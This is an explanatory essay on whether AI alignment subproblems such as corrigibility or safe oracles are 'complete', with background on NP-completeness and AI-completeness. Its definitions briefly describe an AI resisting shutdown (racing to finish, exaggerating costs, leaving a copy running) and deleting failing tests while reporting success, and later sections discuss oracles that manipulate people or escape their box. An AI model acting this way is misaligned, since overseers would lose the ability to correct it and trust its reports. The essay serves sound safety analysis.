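# Alignment-completeness: would solving one part of AI alignment solve the whole?

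## What "complete" means in complexity theory, and the alignment terms needed

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want. Some writers claim that certain subproblems, such as building an AI that reliably accepts correction, are "complete", meaning that anyone who solved one of them could then solve all of alignment. If they are right, none of these subproblems is an easier first step.

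The word "complete" comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. It entered alignment through "AI-complete", an older label for tasks that seem to require human-level general intelligence. In complexity theory, "complete" has an exact meaning, and calling a problem complete requires a proof. Much of the dispute over alignment-completeness is about how much of that meaning still applies in alignment.

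### Problems, instances and polynomial time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any of infinitely many inputs. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. An algorithm solves the problem only if it answers every instance correctly, and theorists normally measure its running time by the slowest instance of each length. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time. At n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

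P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists expect that NP also contains problems outside P, but the question is still open.

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes it true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking one only requires plugging in its values. The variant 3-SAT restricts the formula to clauses joined by "and", where each clause is three literals joined by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation.

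### Reductions, with one worked through

A reduction from problem A to problem B uses a solver for B to solve A, with at most polynomial extra time. The two main kinds are many-one reductions and Turing reductions. A many-one reduction translates each instance of A into a single instance of B with the same answer, so one call to the solver for B is enough. A Turing reduction can call the solver many times, choose later questions based on earlier answers, and do further work on the results.

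The many-one reduction from 3-SAT to a problem called independent set is short enough to give in full. An instance of independent set is a graph (a set of points, or vertices, with lines, or edges, between some pairs) together with a number k. The question is whether the graph contains k vertices with no edge between any two of them. Mount (2025), in *NP-Completeness*, a set of lecture notes, compares this to inviting as many friends as possible to a party when some pairs do not get along. Take the formula

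(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z).

The graph has one vertex for each literal in each clause, which gives 6 vertices. Edges join the three vertices of each clause into a triangle, which makes 6 edges. Edges also join every pair of vertices that contradict each other. Here x in the first clause contradicts not-x in the second, and z contradicts not-z, which adds 2 edges for a total of 8. The two y vertices agree, so no edge joins them. We set k to the number of clauses, which is 2. The question about the formula is now whether the graph contains 2 vertices with no edge between them.

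It does. The two y vertices work, and they translate back into any assignment where y is true, whatever the values of x and z. Choosing x from the first clause and not-z from the second also works, and translates into x true and z false. An edge rules out the pair x and not-x, as it should, because no assignment makes both true.

A reduction must preserve the answer for every formula, so the proof needs an argument in each direction. Suppose some assignment satisfies a formula with k clauses. Each clause then has at least one true literal, so choose the vertex for one true literal in each clause. These vertices lie in different triangles, and no two contradict each other because their literals are all true under the same assignment, so they form an independent set of size k. Conversely, suppose the graph has an independent set of size k. No two of its vertices can come from the same triangle,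 so it has exactly one per clause. No two contradict each other, so one assignment can make all their literals true and satisfy every clause.

A formula whose answer is "no" also becomes a graph whose answer is "no". For example, consider the formula made of all eight clauses that use x, y and z once each, one clause for each pattern of negations. Any assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Its graph has 24 vertices, and the largest independent set has 7, which is less than the required k of 8.

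The translation did not determine whether the formula was satisfiable. It treated every literal alike, and Mount warns students that a reduction that treats them differently is probably wrong. It also took little computation, because a formula with k clauses yields 3k vertices, and a program can look at each pair once to decide whether to draw an edge. The resulting question about graphs therefore keeps all the difficulty of 3-SAT.

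### Membership, hardness and the first complete problem

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP (membership) and every problem in NP reduces to it (hardness). Membership means the problem is no harder than the class allows. A problem can meet one condition and fail the other. The halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, is NP-hard. Anyone who could solve it could also solve satisfiability, by writing a program that tries every assignment and stops only if it finds one that works. But the halting problem is not in NP, because no algorithm solves it and every problem in NP can be solved by some algorithm. Checking whether a list is in alphabetical order is in NP, but it is not NP-hard unless P equals NP.

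Hardness is a claim about infinitely many problems, and Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, found a way to deal with all of them together. Every problem in NP has, by definition, a machine that can guess a certificate and check it within a polynomial number of steps. Cook showed how to describe a run of any such machine as one long Boolean formula. Its variables record the symbol on each square of the machine's tape, the square being read, and the machine's internal state at each step. Its clauses require that the machine read exactly one square at a time, that the run begin with the given input, that each step follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the machine at some point accept. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine can accept the input. Because the run takes polynomially many steps, the formula's length is also polynomial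 in the length of the input. A fast solver for satisfiability could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Cook instead stated his theorem as a reduction to tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. The machine accepts exactly when the negation of its formula is *not* a tautology, so the reduction has to reverse the solver's answer, which a Turing reduction permits but a many-one reduction does not. According to Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, the explicit distinction between the two kinds came a year later, and Cook's proofs had in essence needed only the many-one kind.

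Leonid Levin, then a student in Moscow, reached much the same result independently. His two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), listed six search problems to which all others of their type reduce, but omitted the proofs. Computer scientists now usually call the result the Cook–Levin theorem.

If A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C. So once one problem had been proved complete, researchers could prove a new problem hard by reducing a known hard problem to it, without arguing about the whole of NP again. Karp (1972), in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, used this to build a tree of 21 complete problems with satisfiability at the root. One branch runs from satisfiability to 3-SAT, then to colouring the vertices of a graph, then to covering a set with non-overlapping pieces, and then to the knapsack problem of choosing numbers that add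 up to a target. Johnson counts 19 of the 21 as additions to what Cook had shown. All 21 are in NP, so each also reduces back to satisfiability, and either all have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Researchers have since added thousands more.

However, the reductions had to be found one at a time, and some never were. Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, a reprint with a new introduction, recalls that most came easily but that he was frustrated by his failure to classify linear programming, graph isomorphism (whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels) and primality. Linear programming and primality later turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms, which explains why no reduction had been found for them. Resemblance to a complete problem is also poor evidence that a problem is complete. The version of 3-SAT with two literals per clause instead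 of three looks almost identical, but it is in P.

### Two readings of one reduction

If 3-SAT reduces to independent set, then independent set is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and anyone with a fast algorithm for independent set has one for 3-SAT. These are the same fact, but they suggest opposite plans of work. Cook thought it fruitless to look for a fast algorithm for one of his graph problems, because success would bring fast algorithms for many other problems that seemed intractable. A researcher with a promising idea for independent set could cite the same reduction as a reason to continue, because success would be so valuable. The reduction alone doesn't settle which plan is better, but the fact that able people had worked on many of the equivalent problems and found no fast method favours Cook's view.

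The same ambiguity arises in alignment. Let V be the whole problem and S a subproblem such as corrigibility. If V reduces to S, then S is at least as hard as V, so starting with S doesn't mean starting with something easier. The reduction also means that a solver for S yields a solution to V, which is encouraging if S seems within reach.

The direction of a reduction also matters, and it is easy to get backwards. "S reduces to V" means only that a solution to V, the whole, would give you a solution to S, the part. S could still be far easier than V. Every problem in P reduces to 3-SAT, including sorting a list, but that doesn't make sorting hard.

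### The alignment terms

*Full value alignment* means building a very capable AI that pursues what humans value, without needing later correction. It is the "whole" in the claim that solving one part of alignment would solve the whole. Suppose such an AI runs a region's water supply for decades and meets a drought that nobody planned for. It would divide the water among farms, homes and the river in a way that the people affected would endorse on reflection, even with no engineer standing by to overrule it.

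The word "alignment" on its own often means something narrower. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them is still aligned in this sense, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI could even build a misaligned successor by mistake. Other writers also use "alignment" to cover finding out what people's values are, which Christiano deliberately excludes. An AI could therefore be aligned in his sense and still fall well short of full value alignment.

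A *minimal target* is an aim for an AI that is more modest than full value alignment and, according to its proponents, easier to achieve. One example is an AI that only answers questions. A chemist asks it why a batch of paint keeps cracking, and it gives the most likely cause, then does nothing until the next question. Proponents hope that nobody would have to tell such an AI how to weigh farms against rivers.

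*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. For example, suppose an AI is halfway through reorganising a warehouse when the managers decide to switch it off because they think its plan is a mistake. If the AI is corrigible but thinks the plan is sound, it may tell them so, once and accurately, and then it stops. It does not rush to finish before they switch it off, exaggerate the downsides of stopping, or leave a copy of itself running elsewhere.

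*Honesty* is an AI's disposition to report what it believes and not to create false beliefs. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to repair some software, and two of forty tests still fail afterward. An honest AI reports the two failures. Deleting those tests and announcing that all remaining tests pass would be dishonest, because the announcement would be literally true but would leave the programmer with a false belief. An AI can be honest and still be wrong, for example if it sincerely misdiagnoses the fault.

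With these terms, the claim can take the same two-part form as NP-completeness. A subproblem is *alignment-complete* if solving it would yield a solution to full value alignment, and solving full value alignment would also solve the subproblem. The first condition corresponds to hardness and the second to membership. An older name for much the same idea is "FAI-complete" (FAI is "Friendly AI").

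## How AI-completeness was coined and formalised with human oracles

AI researchers began to use "AI-complete" in the 1980s, when they could build programs that did well on a narrow subject but badly just outside it. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, described the best-known kind, the expert system. Such a program used hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules about one small domain, and a moderately complex system took about two years to build. It failed as soon as a task went beyond what its programmers had foreseen, because it had no common sense and could not learn. Reading news stories and interpreting photographs of a street both seem to need that missing common sense, which suggested that the hard problems of AI might really be one problem.

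### The informal term

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT for part of her career, usually gets the credit for the term "AI-complete", but the evidence is second-hand. Wikipedia's *Fanya Montalvo* and Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) both credit her, but Šekrst cites a paper by Mallery and nothing by Montalvo. Erik Mueller had used the term a year before Mallery's paper, in his 1987 doctoral thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that "if we could solve" any one problem in artificial intelligence, we could solve all the others.

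Eric Raymond's 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, traces the word to MIT and Stanford. It defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it presupposes the creation of a human-level intelligence, which makes it "just too hard". Its examples are a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Its only evidence is that all attempts so far had foundered on the amount of context and intelligence these problems seem to require, and it gives no reduction of one problem to another. Later versions kept the argument but changed the date in "so far (1991)" to 1996 in the copy at Cool Jargon of the Day's *AI-complete* and to 2003 in the Jargon File's *AI-complete* page.

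Mueller's claim and the Jargon File's are not quite the same. Mueller's claim is, in outline, a reduction in which a solver for one AI problem could be used to solve the rest. The Jargon File's claim is that a solution must contain a general intelligence. But a vision system could contain a general intelligence and still be useless for other problems if it only output a list of the objects in a picture. Much of the trouble with AI-completeness comes from treating these two claims as one.

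The best-known list of AI-complete areas comes from Stuart Shapiro's article in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*. In his 2012 conference paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy quotes Shapiro's reasons for including four areas: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. Šekrst's summary of Shapiro's article adds learning and robotics. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. This argument goes directly from what the system must know to what it can do. He included problem solving because any area of AI can be seen as consisting of problems to solve, which is true only because the phrase is so broad. He was more careful about vision, writing that general intelligence may be necessary if we take "interpreting"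 an image broadly enough. His argument doesn't apply to systems that interpret images in a narrower sense.

### Hardness by agreement

In 2003, Luis von Ahn and three colleagues needed an exact definition of a hard AI problem because they were designing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They wanted the security of a puzzle to rest on a problem that programs could not solve. In their definition, which Yampolskiy reproduces, an AI problem is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over S, and f gives the right answer to each instance. Some fraction α > 0 of humans must answer an instance drawn from D correctly with probability above a threshold δ. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it takes time at most τ on any instance and answers correctly with probability at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program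 is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one would be hard to find.

Suppose the instances are pictures of distorted words, δ is 0.9 and τ is one second. The problem is hard if a tenth of people read 95 per cent of the pictures correctly, the best program reads 40 per cent, and researchers expect no quick improvement.

This definition is far from NP-hardness, because it depends on the date and on opinion and makes no claim about a whole class of problems. Yampolskiy remarks that under it a problem must be hard if researchers say it is. Šekrst also objects to settling the matter by counting experts, though she notes that von Ahn's group had warned against reading the definition philosophically. The definition is adequate for website security, because a site only needs a puzzle that today's attackers can't solve. Šekrst cites 2018 work in which a program solved several sites'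 CAPTCHAs with complete accuracy, after which those puzzles no longer counted as hard under the definition.

The group did make one argument that resembles a reduction. They argued that a program that reliably beat a CAPTCHA could be used to solve an unsolved AI problem, so either the CAPTCHA stays secure or AI research advances. However, the program would solve only the problem underlying that CAPTCHA, and the argument doesn't show that this would solve the rest of AI.

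### Putting a person inside the computation

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, built a complexity model that includes a human, partly so that researchers could measure progress across AI as a whole rather than one problem at a time. The model uses a human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary computer that can pass questions to a person. It treats the person as a *human oracle*, a black box that answers whatever humans can answer.

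Yampolskiy sets out four versions of the oracle. The plain version represents the human as a set of yes-or-no problems that the human can each decide in a single step. The timed version pairs each problem with a function f, where the human takes f(n) time on an input of length n. The noisy version pairs each problem with a probability p that the human answers correctly. The paid version adds a utility function, because people do better when paid.

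These details affect what the machine can do. If each person is right with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent, a machine that asks five people and takes the majority answer is right about 94 per cent of the time, but this takes five times as much human work as asking one. If everyone makes the same mistake, asking more people does not improve the machine's accuracy.

The complexity of a problem is then a pair, with the human's work first and the machine's second. Šekrst gives some examples. Reading printed or handwritten text is likely to have complexity ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩, which means that the human's work is constant for any length of text, while the machine's grows polynomially. In the Turing test, an examiner questions a hidden partner and must judge whether it is human. A conversation of n sentences has complexity ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩ if the human oracle remembers the earlier sentences.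 If the machine has to resend the whole history at each turn, it sends 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences, or 210 instead of 20 for a 20-sentence conversation, so its work rises to O(n²). If the human also takes time to read all of it, the human's work is O(n²) too.

The pair is a useful measure of how much human work remains, but it doesn't make the Turing test and text recognition equivalent, and isn't meant to. The three figures for the Turing test differ only in who keeps the transcript and who reads it, so they measure how the transcript is handled more than they measure intelligence.

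In 2010, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz returned to sorting problems into classes. As Yampolskiy describes their scheme, a problem is AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem. The scheme treats all other problems as being of no interest to researchers on general intelligence. AGI-hard is defined much like NP-hard, but AGI-bound is not defined like NP, because it sets a minimum difficulty for a problem, whereas membership in NP sets a maximum. People who disagree about whether vision or translation is AI-complete are also disagreeing about whether it requires human-level intelligence, so they would have to settle that question before they could use the scheme.

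### Yampolskiy's three classes

Yampolskiy puts the ceiling back. He defines an AI problem as any problem that the human oracle can solve, and then follows the pattern of NP:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm converts any AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem Turing-reduces to it in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-easy if a machine with an oracle for some AI problem can solve it in polynomial time.

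"AI-easy" is a misleading name, because every AI problem is AI-easy, including the AI-complete ones. A machine with an oracle for the problem can solve it by querying the oracle.

Yampolskiy describes the oracle as a function called Human, which takes one string of text or data and returns another. It has two versions. HumanBest can compute anything that "the union of all human minds" can compute. HumanAverage returns the average decision of human minds as their number goes to infinity, or some other aggregate where an average makes no sense. A computer may convert data into a form people can use, for example by playing a video that arrives as a string of binary digits. Yampolskiy allows no other help, because the class would then include tasks that computers do well and people do badly, such as arithmetic on very large numbers.

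### The proof for the Turing test

Yampolskiy first proves membership, which he calls trivial. The oracle can solve the Turing test because the test requires human-like performance and the oracle, by definition, performs at a human level.

To prove hardness, he takes any problem h that the oracle can solve, with an input string that encodes the problem and an output string that encodes the solution. He turns the input into a question in the Turing test and the output into the answer that the examiner expects. This conversion takes polynomial time, since it does little more than copy a string. So every AI problem reduces to the Turing test, and the Turing test is AI-complete.

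Unlike the reduction from 3-SAT to independent set, this translation leaves the problem unchanged. An AI problem is a question that humans can answer, and the Turing test accepts any question that humans can answer, so the theorem is close to a statement that the class contains itself. This isn't an error, since NP also has a problem that is complete for equally trivial reasons. That problem is to decide, given a checking machine, an input and a step limit (written as a row of that many marks), whether any certificate makes the machine accept in time. Every problem in NP is a special case of it. Cook's theorem matters because it reduces questions about machines to satisfiability, which is defined without reference to machines. The test for Yampolskiy's theory is whether it ever reduces "whatever people can answer" to a problem that looks narrower.

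The hardness half of the argument also has a gap. Suppose a question calls for a proof that only a handful of specialists could give. HumanBest can give it, so finding it counts as an AI problem. But a program can pass the ordinary Turing test by replying that it has no idea, as most people would, and producing the proof might even reveal that it is a program. So a program that passes need not solve the problem. We can repair the argument by letting the examiner demand the best answer that any human could give. But this changes the task from passing for a human to answering everything that any human can answer, which is AI-complete by definition.

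### The chain to question answering and speech

Yampolskiy then builds a chain of reductions, as Karp did. He first reduces the Turing test to question answering by turning each of the examiner's statements into a question for a question-answering oracle and sending back the reply. He adds that question answering is AI-complete only if the questions can carry information from earlier in the conversation. Without this condition, he says, machines could already handle the problem, and he points to Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

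He next extends the proof from question answering to speech understanding, using a method he credits to Shahaf and Amir. Text-to-speech software reads the written question aloud to the speech oracle. This works only if understanding a spoken question includes answering it, because an oracle that merely transcribes speech would return the original question. The proof therefore covers speech understanding that is broad enough to include question answering, but not dictation.

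Yampolskiy then names fifteen more "strong candidates", including word-sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word is intended), dreaming, foreign policy and managing changes in biomedical vocabularies. The list also includes speech understanding, for which he has just given a reduction, but he gives none for the others.

### Programming and chess

Yampolskiy uses "programming" to mean turning an ordinary-language description into source code that meets every requirement, stated or implied. For example, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that it shouldn't take an hour over each move. Programming is AI-hard because the Turing test reduces to it. For each statement S from the examiner, a machine taking the test can give the programming oracle the transcript so far, have it write a program that responds to S as an average human would, and run that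 program.

Yampolskiy does not consider programming AI-complete, because some programming assignments are beyond the human oracle and so fall outside the class of AI problems. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test". The halting problem likewise falls outside NP, but a theorem rules it out permanently, whereas Yampolskiy claims only that his example isn't known to be solvable by humans. If a team of people wrote such a program, the example would become an AI problem, and he would need another one to keep programming out of the class. Membership in his classes, unlike membership in NP, can therefore change with human skill.

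The hardness half has a simpler weakness. The reduction requires a program that produces one suitable reply to one statement, so the program can be a single line that prints the reply. All the difficulty is in deciding what to say. Like the speech case, this shows that the task as defined can include the whole problem of holding a conversation, but it tells us very little about writing software.

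Yampolskiy excludes chess because a position on a standard board can hold only limited information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which allows at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 237 bits. That is less than 30 characters of ordinary text, so most of an examiner's questions wouldn't fit. This soundly explains why this particular encoding fails, but the argument depends on the size of the board and would not apply to one of unlimited size. Yampolskiy also finds it unsurprising that chess has been one of AI's greatest successes, but the small board did not make chess easy, and people worked on it for decades.

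### What the oracle leaves undefined

The same point about size is also a problem for the theory. A person can read only so many pages in a lifetime, so a real human oracle answers only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of questions, there is a program that looks up the answers in a stored table, even if nobody could ever write the table out. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, so it is uninformative for a finite set. The theory therefore needs an idealised human with unlimited time and patience, and someone has to specify what that human would answer.

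The phrase "union of minds" leaves the oracle's abilities unclear. If we treat each person as the set of problems they can solve, the union is the set of problems that at least one person can solve. But the oracle must then also identify who is right. When one chemist is right and a thousand are wrong, HumanBest returns the right answer, and picking out that chemist may be harder than anything a human can do. On questions of taste, there may be no right answer. Taken literally, the union also includes private knowledge, so supplying your bank password is an AI problem, even though no amount of intelligence would solve it.

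HumanAverage avoids the passwords but gives a different class. If most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, HumanAverage will give that answer. Finding a proof that only specialists can find is an AI problem for HumanBest but not for HumanAverage. The definition of AI-complete doesn't specify which oracle to use, and Yampolskiy's reductions switch between them. His class is based on everything that any human can do, while his programming assignment requires only what an average human would say.

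### Would a solution be general intelligence?

Šekrst accepts that Yampolskiy's framework makes passing the Turing test look like the main step towards general intelligence, but objects to the conclusion people draw from it. She argues that solving an AI-complete problem by computation would certainly count as weak AI (a system that simulates understanding), but that whether it would count as strong AI (real understanding) would still be open, even if the solution ran in polynomial time. She relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which rule-following alone produces answers in Chinese good enough to fool a Chinese speaker, though nothing in the room understands the language.

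How much this takes away from AI-completeness depends on whether "general intelligence" means performance or inner understanding, and Šekrst uses the term in both senses. Early in her chapter, she describes strong AI as a capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task a human can. If that means performance, a solver for a truly complete problem would have it, because every other problem converts into that one. If it means inner understanding, she is right that no reduction could establish it, since the definitions treat the oracle only as a function from strings to strings. Yampolskiy (2013) added a class of "C-complete" problems in a follow-up chapter. Šekrst explains that the C stands for consciousness, and that the human oracle for these problems gives no output, only a new internal state. This separates inner understanding from performance, which seems the right response. The idea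 that solving one problem would solve the rest depends only on performance.

### The task in full and the task engineers build

A more damaging objection is that even if a system has the understanding, people may not be able to use it for anything else. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes, gives the example of a program that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Even if it understands the mathematics, we can't ask it questions, and it won't prove theorems or suggest new ones, because it only translates. The notes summarise this as "interface matters" and conclude that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete. This is the difference between Mueller's claim and the Jargon File's, since human-level translation might well require a general intelligence without giving us one we can use.

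The conclusion is a little too strong, because a narrow interface can convey more information than it seems to. For example, a translator might have to put this into French: "Anna vowed to sell her table if 91 was prime and her desk otherwise. It was gone by noon." A table is feminine in French and a desk (*bureau*) is masculine, so whether "it" becomes *elle* or *il* depends on whether 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the right choice is *il*. Any yes-or-no question can replace the one about 91. If a question has one right answer, we can extract it letter by letter with about five translations per letter, since five yes-or-no answers distinguish 32 possibilities. This is a Turing reduction from question answering to translation. Unlike the step from the Turing test, it ends at a problem that looks narrower than the one it started from.

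But the reduction needs a translator that gets every sentence right, including sentences written only to hide a question in them, which no customer sends. A company could sell an excellent translator that guesses at Anna's furniture, and we would learn nothing from the reduction about how hard that product was to build. Yampolskiy's proofs have the same limit, as his remark about Watson shows. They show that a task with unrestricted inputs contains all the others, but engineers nearly always build for a restricted version. Similarly, even if someone proved that full value alignment reduces to corrigibility in every conceivable situation, we would still not know how hard it is to build a warehouse AI that stops when its managers switch it off.

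## The case that safe subproblems are as hard as the whole

The alignment version of the claim began as an analogy with AI-completeness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept meeting people who wanted to make a superintelligent AI safe by limiting what it did, for example to answering questions. He thought such limits hid the hard part of the problem without removing it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that clever proposals of this kind tend to meet "exactly the same problem in slightly less obvious ways". He described some of the question-answering designs as "FAI-complete".

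### What "FAI-complete" means

The LessWrong wiki entry *Fai-Complete* defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it is "equivalent to creating Friendly AI". It attributes to MIRI the view that any safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete, and gives three examples. An oracle AI only answers questions. A tool AI makes no decisions of its own and is "just a calculator". A nanny AI is somewhat more intelligent than people, and its only job is to stop anyone from building a more advanced AI until safer ones are ready.

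The strength of this claim depends on what "Friendly AI" means, which writers disagreed about. Kaj Sotala collected examples in a comment on Chris Hallquist's *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012). Yudkowsky often used the term for any powerful AI that benefits people and does not harm them, while some of his critics used it for his own proposed design. In the broad sense, a safe and beneficial oracle is a Friendly AI by definition, so calling it FAI-complete adds nothing. Yudkowsky's own design was an AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If "Friendly AI" means that design, the claim is substantial, because it implies that anyone who could build a safe question-answerer could also build an AI that pursues what humans value, which is close to full value alignment.

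Supporters of the claim argue for it in two ways, often in the same paragraph. In a containment argument, they claim that a useful safe system already includes the full solution, so someone could extract it. This is a reduction in the sense used in complexity theory. In a shared-obstacle argument, they claim that every approach meets the same difficulty, so a more modest design saves little work. This is not a reduction, because two problems can share an obstacle and still differ in difficulty.

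### Asking an oracle for the solution

Yudkowsky's containment argument about oracles fits into one sentence of his essay. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. A safe superintelligent oracle correctly answers any question that someone types in English.
2. "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" is a question in English.
3. A correct answer to it is a program for a Friendly AI.

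Anyone with such an oracle can therefore get a Friendly AI by asking one question, so building the oracle is at least as hard as solving the whole problem.

The LessWrong entry gives the question as "What should I do?", which is a different reduction because it needs many calls to the oracle and someone to carry out the answers, while a request for code needs only one call. For example, the manager of a region's water supply could ask every morning how much to send to the farms, the homes and the river, and then open the valves accordingly. Together, the manager and the oracle would do what a Friendly AI would do, though only as fast as the manager could work. Both versions reduce the problem of building a Friendly AI to the problem of building the oracle, which is the direction needed to show that the oracle is at least as hard to build.

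Yudkowsky also made a shared-obstacle argument about oracles. People who propose them often say that an oracle would need no goals because it would just answer questions. He replied that answering only feels effortless. When someone asks you the time and you say 7:30, you don't notice wanting anything, but you rely on a brain that evolution shaped and a watch that you chose to buy. A superintelligent oracle would have to decide which information to gather and which methods to use, then find a good answer among an enormous number of bad ones. That takes a powerful search, which is dangerous if its target is even slightly wrong. For example, an oracle that aimed to answer as many questions as possible might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

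One possible reply is that an oracle can search for answers without searching for ways to affect the world. Some later writers suggested an oracle that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and prints its best guess, without predicting what the reader will do with it. Such an oracle could be wrong, but nothing in its search would favour a false answer because of how people would react. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an oracle needs a great deal of optimisation, but not that this optimisation must extend to the outside world.

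He called the task of making an oracle behave as its designers intend a "big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", though he did not say that oracles were impossible. When a reader asked whether an oracle might be a sensible first step, he answered in a comment that people should call it a "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work and give the AI a full understanding of "should".

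### Oracles for narrower questions

An oracle that correctly answers "What should I do?" has to know what people value, but an oracle for narrower questions may not. This is a gap in the first premise, which treats a safe oracle as one that answers every question correctly. An oracle could also be safe by declining most questions or accepting only one kind. *Oracle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped found, describes an oracle that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to the entry, we might be able to build that oracle safely, but "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world".

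With that concession, the containment argument is that an oracle either answers a wide enough range of questions to change the world's prospects, in which case it must understand human values, or is safe but too narrow to help much. But many possible oracles lie between these two. One that could identify which of a million compounds will stop a virus from copying itself would be extremely useful without knowing how to weigh farms against rivers. Supporters of the claim would need to show that no oracle in this middle range is useful enough. That depends on the oracle's purpose, since speeding up medicine is a less demanding goal than preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

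*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that oracles are easier to make safe. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give a free-acting AI different values, but the paper says they would all agree that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Specifying any group's values in full would take a very long description, so the paper estimates that a safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder" than a safe oracle.

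This works for questions of fact, but the agreement breaks down if the oracle must also answer "What should I do?" A libertarian and a communist who ask how to share out a river will not agree about which answer is accurate. The length of a specification is also a poor guide to how hard it is to make an AI follow it. The paper points out that even a rule to stay in the box requires a definition of the oracle that covers copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and separate programs that together behave like it. The paper also grants that a complete solution to controlling an oracle's motives would amount to a friendly AI, but adds that partial solutions are still worth having.

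Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, tried to cover all the types of oracle at once. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, concluded that the proposals he examined were mostly either unsafe or FAI-complete. Alignment Forum's *oracle ai*, a wiki entry, describes three types:

- An Advisor gathers data and works out what we ought to do.
- A Question-Answerer gathers data and answers a particular question.
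- A Predictor takes a body of data and gives probabilities for what data will come next.

The entry describes the Advisor as FAI-complete, which follows almost directly from its job. According to the entry, a Question-Answerer may be hard to tell apart from an Advisor, and its answers may be hard to keep safe. A Predictor might begin to seek goals or influence people through its predictions. These are reasons to think the designs are dangerous, but they don't show that making them safe would take a full theory of human values. "Unsafe or FAI-complete" is therefore a weaker conclusion than "FAI-complete", since someone might find an easier way to remove the danger. The same entry, in the copy at GreaterWrong's *oracle ai*, does make the stronger claim for any oracle that has goals. Such an oracle would need a full specification of human values, and people who could write one could "just build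 a Friendly AI" instead.

### Tools that only make suggestions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI in 2012 for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky hoped that a much more capable AI could work the same way, showing people plans and leaving the decisions to them.

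In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) accepted that a tool would avoid the problems of self-modification if it never rewrote its own code, but thought this "eliminates only one dimension of the work". Its designers would still have to explain how it would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user.

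The last of these shows why he thought a tool was less simple than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The full reason for a superhuman planner's advice would often be similarly large, so its designers would need it to select explanations people can understand. They would then have to decide what makes one explanation better than another.

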